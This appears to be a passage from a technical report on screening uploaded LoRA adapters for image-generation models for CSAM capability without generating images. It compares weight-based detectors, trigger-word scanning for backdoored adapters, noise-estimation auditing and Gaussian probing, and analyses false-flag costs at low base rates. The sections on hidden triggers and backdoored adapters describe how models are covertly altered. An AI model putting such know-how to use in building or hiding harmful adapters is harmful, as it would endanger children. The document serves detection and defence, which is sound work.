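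Missing faces would be an even bigger problem for the age detector. Lin and colleagues cropped every picture in their collection to the face, so the detector learned about age from adapters trained on close-up faces. An adapter trained on images without faces might contain very little that the detector can use. Stand-ins based on clothed full-length figures or drawings could partly fill this gap and would be just as legal to make.

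Africa and colleagues say that tests on harmless stand-ins do not guarantee that the method works on CSAM adapters. They also did not test it on the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. About half of the uploads in their survey with detailed training records had changed the text encoder. In one version of the Sprigatito experiment that used a scrambled name, a LoRA on the image network alone taught the model the character but could not reliably add glasses. Adding a LoRA on the text encoder fixed this. Some of an adapter's ability to combine concepts may therefore be in weights that the detector does not read.

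Some adapters also lack the attention layers that the main detector uses. In the survey, this was true of about a fifth of the adapters with readable structure. This looks fixable, since u₁ from other layers worked equally well in a small test with 120 adapters, but a platform would need an additional detector for those files.

Finally, each adapter in the study had a single concept, whereas real ones often have several. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) distinguishes the main concept an adapter's creator meant to teach from others that the training affects incidentally. A prohibited concept could also be a deliberate but minor part of an adapter, and u₁ could miss it because it records only the strongest change in each layer. Using the three strongest directions raised the AUROC on the seven categories from 0.979 to 0.985, but those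 adapters each had only one subject, so the result does not show whether the extra directions would help detect a minor one.

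## Experiments that probe a model's internal responses

Behavioural probing runs the adapted model on chosen inputs and measures the response. This gives more direct evidence of what an adapter does than reading its weights without running the model, but for CSAM the measurement has to stop before the response becomes an image.

### Prompting a model and classifying its images

The usual way to check an adapter is to write prompts that might produce the content in question, generate images, and classify them by eye or with software. A platform generally cannot lawfully do this with a suspected CSAM adapter.

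The procedure is also unreliable where it is legal. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it in *What Lurks Within?* on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters that they had trained on pictures of celebrities. In the simplest version, they used software to caption pictures of a celebrity, generated images from those captions, and ran a classifier to look for the celebrity in the generated images. The classifier recognised only 6% of the celebrities that the adapters had learned.

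Two more elaborate methods, PEZ and UnlearnDiff, adjusted the wording of a prompt until it fitted the target. With the same classifier, PEZ was 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. UnlearnDiff detected 92% of the celebrities that were present, but also falsely detected about three quarters of those that were absent. The classifier was 89% accurate on real photographs, and Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the error to differences between photographs and generated images.

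Prompts that activate an adapter are hard to find because it may respond mainly to a trigger word that only its maker knows. Yuan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word. Others used invented words such as "ohwx", which nobody would guess from the subject.

Searching for a good prompt is also slow. PEZ took about 19 minutes to check one adapter for one celebrity. At that rate, a single machine would need nearly four years to check the example platform's 100,000 uploads for one concept.

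### Searching for trigger words without making images

It is possible to look for trigger words without running the denoising process. When an encoded word z enters an adapted layer, the adapter adds BAz to the output. With the singular value decomposition of BA, the size of this addition is

‖BAz‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀz)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀz)² + …

The adapter responds strongly to words that line up with its main input directions, v₁, v₂ and so on. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* uses this to search a huge number of possible prompts with little compute. The method then generates images for a shortlist, with and without the adapter, and picks the prompt whose adapter images are most consistent with each other and most different from the base model's. A platform could not lawfully generate these images with a CSAM adapter. A moderator could read the shortlist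 instead, but the words alone would be weaker evidence.

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) inserts every word and word fragment in the text encoder's vocabulary into four simple phrases, such as "a photo of …", and measures how strongly the adapter's cross-attention layers respond. It then divides the total response to the top 5 words by the total for the top 20. A high ratio means the adapter reacts to a handful of words far more than to any others, as it might if it had a hidden trigger. For adapters that change the text encoder, it also measures how far each word's encoding moves. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds.

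The method needs no harmful examples for training. Liu and Zhang compared each adapter with 200 benign ones and flagged it if it scored at or above their 90th percentile. They tested this on 840 backdoored adapters, made with published attack methods, and 840 popular public adapters. The scan detected 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the public ones. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile reduced these figures to 84.3% and 5.2%. In 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least part of the trigger was among the five highest-ranked words.

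This method successfully detects hidden triggers with only benign adapters as examples, but it does not detect prohibited subjects. A CSAM adapter that responds to plain descriptions needs no hidden trigger. If an adapter does have one, the trigger may be a meaningless string, and the moderator would then learn how to activate the adapter but not what it would generate.

### Comparing an adapter's errors with the base model's

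Yuan and colleagues developed Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA) as an alternative to prompting. It starts from existing pictures of the target, such as a particular celebrity. The auditor adds a known amount of noise to a picture, then has the base model estimate that noise with and without the adapter. If the adapter has learned the celebrity, it should improve the estimate more for pictures of that person than for unrelated pictures.

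Let z be the noisy picture at step t, p the prompt and ε the noise that the auditor added. Write f(W) for the base model's estimate of the noise and f(W′) for the adapted model's. The calibrated error is

L = E[ ‖f(W′) − ε‖² − ‖f(W) − ε‖² ]

where E is an average over pictures of the target. A low value suggests that the adapter has learned the target.

Both estimates depend on the prompt, and the auditor doesn't know the right prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of prompt matters much less late in the denoising process. By then the picture's content is largely settled, and the model is filling in detail. For the same reason, the late steps also reveal less about the subject.

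Their solution is the conditional calibrated error, which treats the two halves of the process differently:

- For the late half, t ≤ T/2, it uses the formula above. T is the total number of steps, and t counts down to zero as the image becomes clean.
- For the early half, t > T/2, it replaces W′ with W″, the adapted model with its cross-attention layers restored to their original weights.

Prompts enter the model through the cross-attention layers, so restoring these layers makes the early measurements less dependent on a missing trigger word. The adapter's changes to other layers remain and can still reveal what it learned.

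To decide whether an error is unusually low, PAIA also computes errors for 100 to 200 pictures of things the adapter probably has not learned, such as other celebrities. An isolation forest learns the usual pattern from these errors. If the errors for about ten pictures of the target look like outliers, PAIA reports that the adapter has learned the target.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA on 320 models they had fine-tuned themselves and 690 from Civitai. In the main tests on their own models, PAIA was 92% accurate for both celebrities and cartoon characters. It did at least as well when they had trained the adapter with an unrelated trigger word. On the Civitai models, accuracy ranged from 92.7% for films to 96.9% for cartoons. The precision and recall they report for these models imply false-positive rates between about 3% and 8%.

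Many of the mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film. This would be a serious weakness in a CSAM detector, which has to distinguish harmful adapters from legal ones trained on pictures of children or on adult pornography.

PAIA is faster than searching for prompts, but by less than the reported 18 to 40 times. That figure is based on 54 seconds per concept, which excludes the time spent processing the unrelated pictures. The auditor has to process these once for every adapter, so the first concept takes about eight minutes. A platform that screens each upload for a single prohibited category would need about eight minutes for each one.

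### Why PAIA does not work for CSAM

PAIA trains its outlier detector only on unrelated pictures, but its test starts from pictures of the target. To check an adapter for CSAM, the auditor would have to add noise to abuse images, so Suriyakumar and colleagues reject the method.

The auditor could instead check the adapter separately against legal pictures of children and legal pictures of adults. This would be another stand-in method, and it would not show whether a detector that recognises the two parts also recognises the combination. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold abuse images could perhaps run PAIA as designed, since estimating noise does not create a new picture. It might not work, because abuse images vary far more than pictures of one celebrity.

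Yuan and colleagues also compared several outlier detectors. On the celebrity adapters, the isolation forest was 92% accurate, a one-class support vector machine 64% and a Gaussian mixture model 53%, although all three used the same errors from the same kind of unrelated pictures. The researchers could tell which detector worked because they knew what each adapter had learned. A platform without any known CSAM adapters could easily choose the wrong detector and not notice.

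In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address the CSAM problem more directly. They require that the suspicious model produce no images, and they assume that its maker may have disguised the prompts. Their proposed framework combines evidence from embeddings, the path the model takes during denoising, its weights, and a neural network that encodes those weights. They leave controlled experiments to future work.

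CameraForensics, a company in Bristol, described the same problem in a proposal of the same title for ESGI, a study group in which mathematicians work on problems from industry. The proposal restricts experiments to harmless concepts such as food and vehicles. It also distinguishes what a model is capable of from what it was intended for, because many models can produce inappropriate material when prompted in a certain way, even though nobody trained them to. A method that measures only capability would flag many of these models.

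### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method called Gaussian probing, which needs neither a prompt nor a reference image. They presented it at ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), a workshop in Seoul in July at one of the main machine-learning conferences. The method has four steps:

1. Generate m grids of random Gaussian noise, the same starting material from which the model normally makes images. Every adapter gets the same grids.
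2. Run the adapted model on each grid for T denoising steps and record the activations in one or more inner layers.
3. Average the activations over all the steps and all the grids. This gives one list of numbers for each adapter.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on these lists, using adapters with known labels.

If H(t, j) stands for the activations at step t for grid j, the list for an adapter is

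Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H(t, j)

A single grid might lead the model towards a beach or a portrait, depending on chance. Averaging over hundreds of grids removes most of this variation and leaves the adapter's general influence. For a small weight change Δ, that influence is approximately linear:

H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J · Δ

J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight, so even a large change to weights that hardly affect the model's computation barely alters the result. This is the main theoretical advantage over reading raw weights, which treats all weights as equally important.

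Gaussian probing also avoids some practical problems of weight-based detectors. Its list has the same length whatever the adapter's rank and whichever layers the adapter changes. Africa and colleagues' detector cannot process an adapter that does not change the attention layers.

The choice of layers still matters. Some adapters change only the text encoder, so recording activations only in the image network misses them completely. In the controlled study, adding activations from the text encoder raised recall on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 28 percentage points. On real uploads, no single layer was best by every measure, so Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several. Anyone adapting the method to a new base model would have to choose layers again, and would need labelled adapters to do so.

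The test takes considerable computation. With 512 grids and 30 steps, the model runs 15,360 times per adapter, about as much work as generating 512 images. However, the runs can happen in parallel, and no one has to look at anything.

Whether the method stops short of making an image depends on how an auditor implements it. In *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe quotes Suriyakumar as saying, "We never run the model all the way to the end". The paper describes recording activations over 30 denoising steps without decoding the result. If those 30 steps cover the whole process, the grid at the last step contains very little noise and may already count as an image under US and British law. Stopping much earlier would avoid this, but the early activations may carry less information, and the published results are averages over all 30 steps.

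### Telling adult adapters from safe ones

Before turning to CSAM, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on legal material. For each of three models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, they trained 1,000 adapters on safe-for-work pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. The safe pictures came from public collections of photographs and art, and the adult ones from three collections that the researchers had scanned to remove any CSAM. They varied the rank, learning rate and other settings at random so that the method could not use them to tell the two groups of adapters apart.

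For comparison, they trained classifiers on the raw weights, compressed to 256 numbers per layer. When they split the adapters at random into training and test sets, both methods were almost perfect.

This result is a little surprising because the number of training steps ranged from 1 to 1,000, and an adapter trained for one step would hardly change a model's pictures. If the classifiers recognised even such adapters, they were detecting that an adapter had been trained on adult pictures, whether or not it could produce them. That fits the researchers' definition of a harmful adapter, which depends on the training material, but a platform may not want to remove an adapter that does almost nothing.

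In a harder test, the researchers left out one safe collection and one adult collection during training, then tested the classifiers on adapters from those two. Both methods still did well. Gaussian probing was better on SDXL, but raw weights were better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that Gaussian probing is nonetheless preferable because it responds mainly to adult content. They trained classifiers to tell individual collections apart. A method that detects only adult content should distinguish two collections only when one is safe and the other adult. Gaussian probing came close to this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, but less so on SDXL. The raw weights could distinguish almost any two collections, so they also contain information about other features of the pictures, such as their style.

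This argument is weaker than it looks, because raw weights may contain information about each collection without a classifier for adult content relying on it. A classifier that relied on the quirks of particular collections should do badly on collections it has never seen, yet this is where the raw weights did best on two of the three base models. The quirks could only have helped if the adult collections shared some of them, for example because many of the pictures were video stills or drawings.

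Better evidence comes from about 1,000 SDXL adapters downloaded from Civitai. On these, Gaussian probing and the raw-weight classifier performed about equally, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.920. But a classifier that used only the size of the weight change in each layer did about as well as the raw-weight classifier, probably because makers of adult adapters tend to use higher ranks and learning rates. An uploader can easily change the size of the weights, and when the researchers did so, the raw-weight classifier got worse but Gaussian probing did not.

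### The test on real CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues then ran the only published test of such a detector on adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies held these adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed or generated any abuse images. The roughly 1,000 safe and adult adapters came from Civitai. For each base model, a classifier sorted adapters as safe, adult or CSAM.

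| Base model | CSAM adapters | Correctly classified | 95% lower bound on recall | Safe adapters misclassified as CSAM | Noise grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 81.5% | Under 1% | 512 |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 90% | Under 1% | 512 |
| FLUX | 74 | 74 | 95% | 4.21% | 4 |

The method recognised every CSAM adapter. Using raw weights instead did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87. Suriyakumar and colleagues attributed this to having too few CSAM adapters for the number of weights in each one.

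The lower bounds account for the small samples. If the true recall is R, the chance of catching all n adapters is Rⁿ. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. For the 18 Stable Diffusion adapters, the lower bound is 81.5%, so a detector that misses nearly one CSAM adapter in five could still have achieved the perfect score.

These bounds also assume that the adapters are independent and representative of those a platform would receive. The researchers did not disclose where the adapters came from or how they were verified, to avoid helping people find them. This is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how many people made the adapters. If a few people made most of the 18 using the same pictures or settings, the training set probably contained adapters closely related to the test adapters, and the 18 successes are weaker evidence than they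 appear.

The classifier may also have learned differences between the CSAM and Civitai adapters that had nothing to do with their content, such as the training software. A classifier using raw weights performed poorly, which is some reassurance, because a crude difference in size would probably have helped it too. However, the researchers used only safe and adult adapters, of which they had several collections each, to test whether Gaussian probing responds to content.

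Across the three base models, the classifiers mistook about 2% to 4% of adult adapters for CSAM ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, these mistakes were more common than mistakes with safe adapters, as one would expect, since adult and CSAM adapters both involve sexual content. The errors on FLUX are harder to explain, because the classifier misclassified 4.21% of safe adapters but only 1.90% of adult ones.

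The errors may have occurred because computing and security limits left the researchers with only 4 noise grids for FLUX, so chance features of those grids had more influence on the averages. More grids might reduce the errors. FLUX matters most in practice because it was the base model for over two thirds of the uploads that Africa and colleagues surveyed. On the example platform, an error rate of 4.21% would mean about 4,200 false flags.

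Zewe reports that the method identified CSAM adapters with "100 percent accuracy". That figure is the recall, and it leaves out the method's false positives. The paper more cautiously presents the results as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in use.

### Training on real positive examples

All the classifiers in the study trained on real CSAM adapters, so the study does not show that a platform can detect such adapters without positive examples. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, in which the adapters take turns as training and test data. In each round, the classifier trained on 70% of the adapters, including about 13 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 24 for SDXL and 52 for FLUX. It was then tested on adapters left out of its training, though it had always trained on others of the same kind.

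The results support the arrangement in which an authorised body trains the classifier. About a dozen examples were enough for the classifier to recognise all the others in the collection, so a body with only a few examples could build a useful classifier. Gaussian probing suits this arrangement because the lists of averaged activations are short and a linear classifier has few weights to learn.

To find out whether the method works without positive examples, researchers would have to fit a detector to only the safe and adult adapters, then check how it scores the CSAM adapters. The averaged activations contain enough information to separate the three groups. But the weights in the experiments by Africa and colleagues also contained enough information to separate groups, and novelty detection still did no better than chance on faces.

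### Why the probes stay random

Random noise is probably not the most informative input. Other researchers who study neural networks this way often start with random probes and then adjust them to make the classifier more accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to adjust theirs, and they advise others to be careful about doing so. The inputs that best distinguish a CSAM adapter from a benign one may be those that push the model towards producing CSAM. Searching for such inputs might therefore generate illegal material, and a court might see the search itself as evidence of intent to generate it.

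The warning plausibly extends to prompt searches, even those that generate no images, because a search for the words that most strongly activate a suspected CSAM adapter could produce a working prompt for abuse images. Scanning the same fixed vocabulary for every upload seems easier to defend legally than refining a prompt for one suspicious file, although neither has come before a court.

Probing only with random noise is somewhat less accurate but puts the auditor in a clearer legal position. The auditor does not need a trigger word, but because the probe never supplies one, an adapter that behaves normally until triggered may respond more weakly than one that produces the same content openly.

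### Comparison with the leading singular direction

Africa and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with their own method on their harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method reads u₁, the main output direction of each weight change, without running the model. For Gaussian probing, they ran 1,024 noise grids through 30 denoising steps with an empty prompt.

| Task | AUROC with u₁ | AUROC with Gaussian probing | AUROC with both |
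|---|---|---|---|
| Age group of faces | 0.993 | 0.967 | Not reported |
| Genus of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 | Not reported |
| Seven subject categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |

The u₁ method was better at fine distinctions within one kind of picture. Gaussian probing was slightly better overall on the seven broad categories. It did best on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ did best on age, species, objects and land cover.

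The comparison probably understates what Gaussian probing can do. Africa and colleagues recorded activations only in the middle block of the image network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found that they needed to combine several layers. The middle block was also the weakest place to read u₁, with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.976 for all layers together. The age and genus results therefore compare u₁ from 16 layers with activations from one. A fairer test would use several layers for both.

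Combining u₁ with Gaussian probing worked better than using either alone. On 860 adapters for which they had both kinds of data, Africa and colleagues tried joining the two lists of numbers, averaging the two classifiers' probabilities, and using the more confident classifier for each adapter. All three had AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.995. Their balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers averaged over the categories, was 88% to 90%, compared with 74% for u₁ alone and 82% for Gaussian probing alone.

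These combinations even beat a hypothetical system with an AUROC of 0.988 that always used the better method for each category, so the two methods must make partly different mistakes on adapters within a category. A platform could save computing time by reading u₁ for every upload, which takes little compute, and running Gaussian probing only on those with a suspicious or uncertain score. However, this would lower recall somewhat, because a harmful adapter with a clearly benign u₁ score would never reach the second check.

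These combined classifiers were all trained on labelled examples of every category, and the categories were harmless. Nobody has published results for u₁, alone or in combination, on real CSAM adapters. The authorised bodies that hold the adapters from the Gaussian probing test could test u₁ on them fairly easily.

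## Calculating the cost of false flags when harm is rare

Gaussian probing detected all 74 CSAM adapters for FLUX in its test, but wrongly flagged 4.21% of the safe adapters as CSAM. Whether a platform could use such a detector depends on the number of false flags per correct one and the consequences of each false flag.

### From error rates to precision

Let q be the base rate, t the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N uploads, qN are harmful, and the detector flags qtN of them. The other (1 − q)N are benign, and it flags (1 − q)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

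precision = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson applied it to software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expects people to ignore them.

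The table applies the formula to 100,000 uploads, assuming a recall of 100%. The middle precision column shows the example platform, and the columns on either side use base rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision with 1 harmful adapter | Precision with 10 | Precision with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | about 4,210 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 2.3% |
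| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A flagged file is as likely to be harmful as benign only if the false-positive rate is about as low as the base rate. The number of false flags is almost the same in all three cases because nearly all uploads are benign. A platform can therefore predict its review workload without knowing the base rate, but it needs the base rate to predict how many harmful adapters reviewers will find.

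The first row somewhat overstates false flags for FLUX, since the detector misclassified only 1.90% of adult adapters. If adult content made up 30% of benign uploads, the overall rate would be about 3.5%, or 3,500 false flags.

Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. On the example platform, with f at 0.1%, doubling recall from 50% to 100% raises precision from about 5% to 9%. Cutting f to 0.01% then raises it to 50%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance. In the university lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) repeats Axelsson's advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. On the example platform, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces ten false flags for every harmful adapter.

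Axelsson also describes the fallacy in reverse. A platform could truthfully say that 99.99% of the adapters that passed its screening were benign, but this would be just as true if its detector never flagged anything.

### What a small test cannot exclude

The age detector that Africa and colleagues built made no confident errors on 627 adapters unrelated to age. If its true false-positive rate were f, the probability of this result would be (1 − f)⁶²⁷, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.48%. The test can therefore exclude only rates above about 0.48% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the detector would produce about 480 false flags on the example platform, and its precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

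If a detector makes no errors in n trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign adapters without an error. Africa and colleagues also found no errors with a second age detector, built for SDXL. This supports the method but doesn't halve the limit, because each detector has its own error rate.

The limit is looser for adapters that depict people, which matter most. The detector also made no confident errors on 100 adapters trained on people without age labels, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. If a fifth of the benign uploads depicted people, those alone could produce about 600 false flags.

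These limits also assume that the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will check in use. The 627 test adapters came from a few tidy research collections, with one subject per adapter, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The test of Gaussian probing had the considerable advantage of using real uploads, but it was small. If about half of its roughly 1,000 Civitai adapters were safe, the 4.21% false-positive rate represents about 21 errors. The 95% interval then runs from about 2.7% to 6.3%, or 2,700 to 6,300 false flags per 100,000 safe adapters. Even if the test had produced no false flags on 500 safe adapters, the true rate could still have been as high as about 600 per 100,000.

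### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC equals recall averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. A platform that can handle about 100 false flags per 100,000 uploads can only use rates up to 0.1%, a thousandth of the range being averaged. A detector could catch no harmful adapters at these rates and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

With an AUROC of 0.993, the age detector could therefore be either excellent or useless on the example platform. Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or 0.01% would be more informative, but measuring it takes thousands of benign test adapters.

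Precision measured on a research test set can also mislead, because harmful adapters make up a much larger share of such sets than of a real platform. On a set of 74 CSAM adapters, 500 safe ones and 500 adult ones, the published error rates for FLUX imply about 31 false flags and a precision of 70%. With the same error rates and the same mix of safe and adult adapters, precision on the example platform would be 0.3%.

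### What a false flag costs

Every flag takes up a moderator's time, and the moderator can't generate an image to check whether the adapter is harmful. They can read the description page and the file's header, look at the sample pictures and check what else the uploader has posted, but none of these will show that an adapter is harmless if its maker might have lied. Asking for the training pictures is risky because a guilty uploader could send innocent ones, and the request might bring illegal images onto the platform's servers.

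If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 4,210 false flags would take one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. Reviewing 100 would take 33 hours. In either case, many files would still be neither cleared nor confirmed after review.

A false flag can severely harm an innocent user. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photographs after his phone backed them up. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of emails and family photographs.

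The police could clear this man because they could look at the pictures and learn why he had taken them. Someone who had trained an adapter on family portraits would find it harder to prove their innocence, because an adapter file can't be viewed like a photograph. Their best evidence would be the training images, if they had kept them, but they would still have to prove that they had trained the adapter only on those images.

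Reports also take police time, even when they concern ordinary images and messages. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from the US clearinghouse in 2024, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a release from the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's child-abuse commissioner. Only 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, but staff also had to look through the other 99,375, or 48%.

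That 48% is a share of reports, so it isn't a false-positive rate, which would also count the innocent material that companies scanned without reporting. It isn't exactly the share of mistaken reports either, because a report can be correct under US law and concern something that is legal in Germany. The number that led to further action was smaller still. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the federal police as saying that his office passed on cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times. Several reports can presumably concern the same case, so the rest of the 106,353 weren't necessarily worthless.

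In June 2026, Meister reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the German police were still getting more than 10,000 reports of suspected child abuse each month after an EU law on voluntary scanning had lapsed.

Adapter flags would be a poor addition to this queue. The US clearinghouse received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before, according to figures that Suriyakumar and colleagues cite. If the example platform reported every flag at a false-positive rate of 4.21%, it would add 4,220 reports, only ten of them correct, and each would come with a file that the clearinghouse could not legally run. A company may well report flags before checking them, as Amazon did when it sent a million reports that were mostly mistaken.

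### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an adapter has a probability p of being harmful. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss, C_M. If the platform acts against it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false flag, C_F. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false flag, the platform should act on any adapter with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

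The rule applies to each file separately, so a detector's average precision across all flagged files can be a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold on the example platform catches 7 harmful adapters with 100 false flags, and a looser one catches 9 with 1,000. The looser threshold averages 111 false flags per hit, but its two extra hits add 900 false flags, or 450 each. Loosening the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 450 times as bad as a false flag.

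The rule can't use a classifier's probabilities directly, because they reflect the base rate in its training data. The FLUX test had about 74 CSAM adapters for every 1,000 others. If a classifier trained on that mixture gives an adapter a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance on the example platform is about 0.14%.

Suriyakumar and colleagues assigned each adapter to the most probable of the three classes. That is a reasonable way to report a test, but it ignores how rare CSAM adapters are. A platform could get fewer than 4,210 false flags by requiring a much higher score before flagging a file. We don't know how much recall it would lose, and 74 harmful adapters are enough for only a rough estimate.

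### How high to set the cost of a miss

The case for setting C_M very high is strong. One adapter can produce an unlimited number of images, and offenders make some adapters to depict particular children, including past victims of abuse. Once people have downloaded the file, the platform can't get it back. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that errors in this area can have enormous consequences.

But C_M should measure only the harm that blocking the upload would prevent, because the maker still has the file and can share it privately or on another site. Blocking prevents a lot of harm if the adapter would have been posted openly under a suggestive name, since it would have reached many people who might not otherwise have found it. It prevents less if the maker was using the platform only to store the file for a small group who already had the link.

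The harm from missing a harmful adapter can't be treated as unlimited, because a platform would then have to block every upload. False flags can also put children at risk, because investigators who spend time on mistaken reports have less time for children who are being abused. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. This would most affect people whose legal work closely resembles what the filter targets, such as illustrators of children's books and makers of adult content.

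The same C_M can still justify very different thresholds, because C_F depends on what the platform does with a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a harmful adapter is worth 10,000 moderator reviews. The platform would then review any file with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which on the example platform means any file more suspicious than average. If wrongly reporting someone to the police is as bad as wasting 5,000 reviews, the platform should report only when the probability of harm is above 33%.

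The figure for reviews assumes that a review is always correct. If moderators could confirm only one harmful adapter in ten because they can't generate images, a review would be worth a tenth as much and the threshold would rise to 0.1%. Giving moderators a lawful way to check adapters, for example through an authorised tester, would make it worthwhile to review more files.

### Using two tests in sequence

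A platform can also reduce false flags by running a second test on the files that the first one flags. Suppose each test has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The first test could examine u₁, the main direction of each weight change, in every upload. Gaussian probing could then check the roughly 1,000 flagged files.

If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test repeats 1% of the first test's 1,000 false flags, leaving 10. Recall falls to 95% of 95%, or about 90%, so the platform finds nine harmful adapters. Precision rises from about 1% to 47%.

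Independence is doing nearly all the work here. If both tests have a false-positive rate f and their errors on benign adapters have a correlation of ρ, the share of benign adapters that both tests flag is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

When f is 1%, the first term is 0.01%, so even a small correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The table shows the results for the example platform, with the number of hits held at nine.

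| Correlation between errors | First test's false flags that the second repeats | False flags remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 109 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 505 | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The two tests' false flags are very likely to be somewhat correlated, because both tests examine the same weight change, one directly and the other through its effect on the model's activations. Both could flag an adapter trained on innocent pictures of children because it has something in common with the target.

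Africa and colleagues found the two signals partly independent, but their results are averages over whole categories of harmless adapters. Those averages don't show how often both tests would wrongly flag the same file among the 1% of benign uploads that look most suspicious, and precision depends on those files.

A platform can measure this overlap on its own uploads without any harmful examples. It would run the second test on the roughly 1,010 files that the first test flagged and count the share flagged again. At most ten of those files are harmful, so if the share were 11% or 50%, almost all of the repeated flags would be false on both tests. A share near 2% would be encouraging but harder to interpret, because about half of the repeated flags could be genuine.

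The errors should overlap less if the two tests look for different things, such as children and sexual content. Only the first test would then flag adapters for family portraits, and only the second would flag adapters for ordinary pornography. Both tests could still flag adult adapters with youthful-looking subjects, and nobody has shown that both would flag CSAM adapters.

### Ranking files for review or removing them automatically

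A detector with a precision of about 1% can still help moderators decide what to review first, because a flagged file on the example platform is about ninety times as likely to be harmful as a random upload. Africa and colleagues suggest using their detector's confidence to prioritise adapters for review. A moderator can check a file without the uploader knowing, so a false flag takes up only the moderator's time.

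If the platform instead removed every flagged file automatically, closed the accounts and filed reports, up to 1,000 innocent people could face what happened to the father in San Francisco. No published result for an adapter detector comes close to justifying this. Even if errors were independent, which is a favourable assumption, about half of the two-stage screen's flags would be wrong.

Delaying publication is a less disruptive precaution. If the platform holds a flagged file for an hour while the second test runs, most innocent uploaders will hardly notice. But holding it until someone proves it benign amounts to removal, because nobody can ever prove that for many files.

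A platform could also wait for more evidence about the uploader. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. An adapter platform could apply this idea by reviewing a user's whole account only after a second flag. If someone uploads ten benign adapters and the false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.6%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.4%.

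Here too the calculation assumes independent errors, but one person's adapters often share a subject, a style and training settings, so an illustrator who trains ten adapters on picture-book children might get ten false flags. The rule would also miss an offender who opens a new account for each upload. Unless the platform hides the first flagged file while it waits for a second flag, other people can download that file.

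## Evidence from deployed fraud and intrusion detection

Banks and network security teams have spent decades looking for rare fraud and intrusions with few confirmed examples. In network security, detectors trained only on normal activity have a poor record. The card fraud systems that work depend on investigators and customers, who eventually find out which alarms were right.

### Why few networks used anomaly detection

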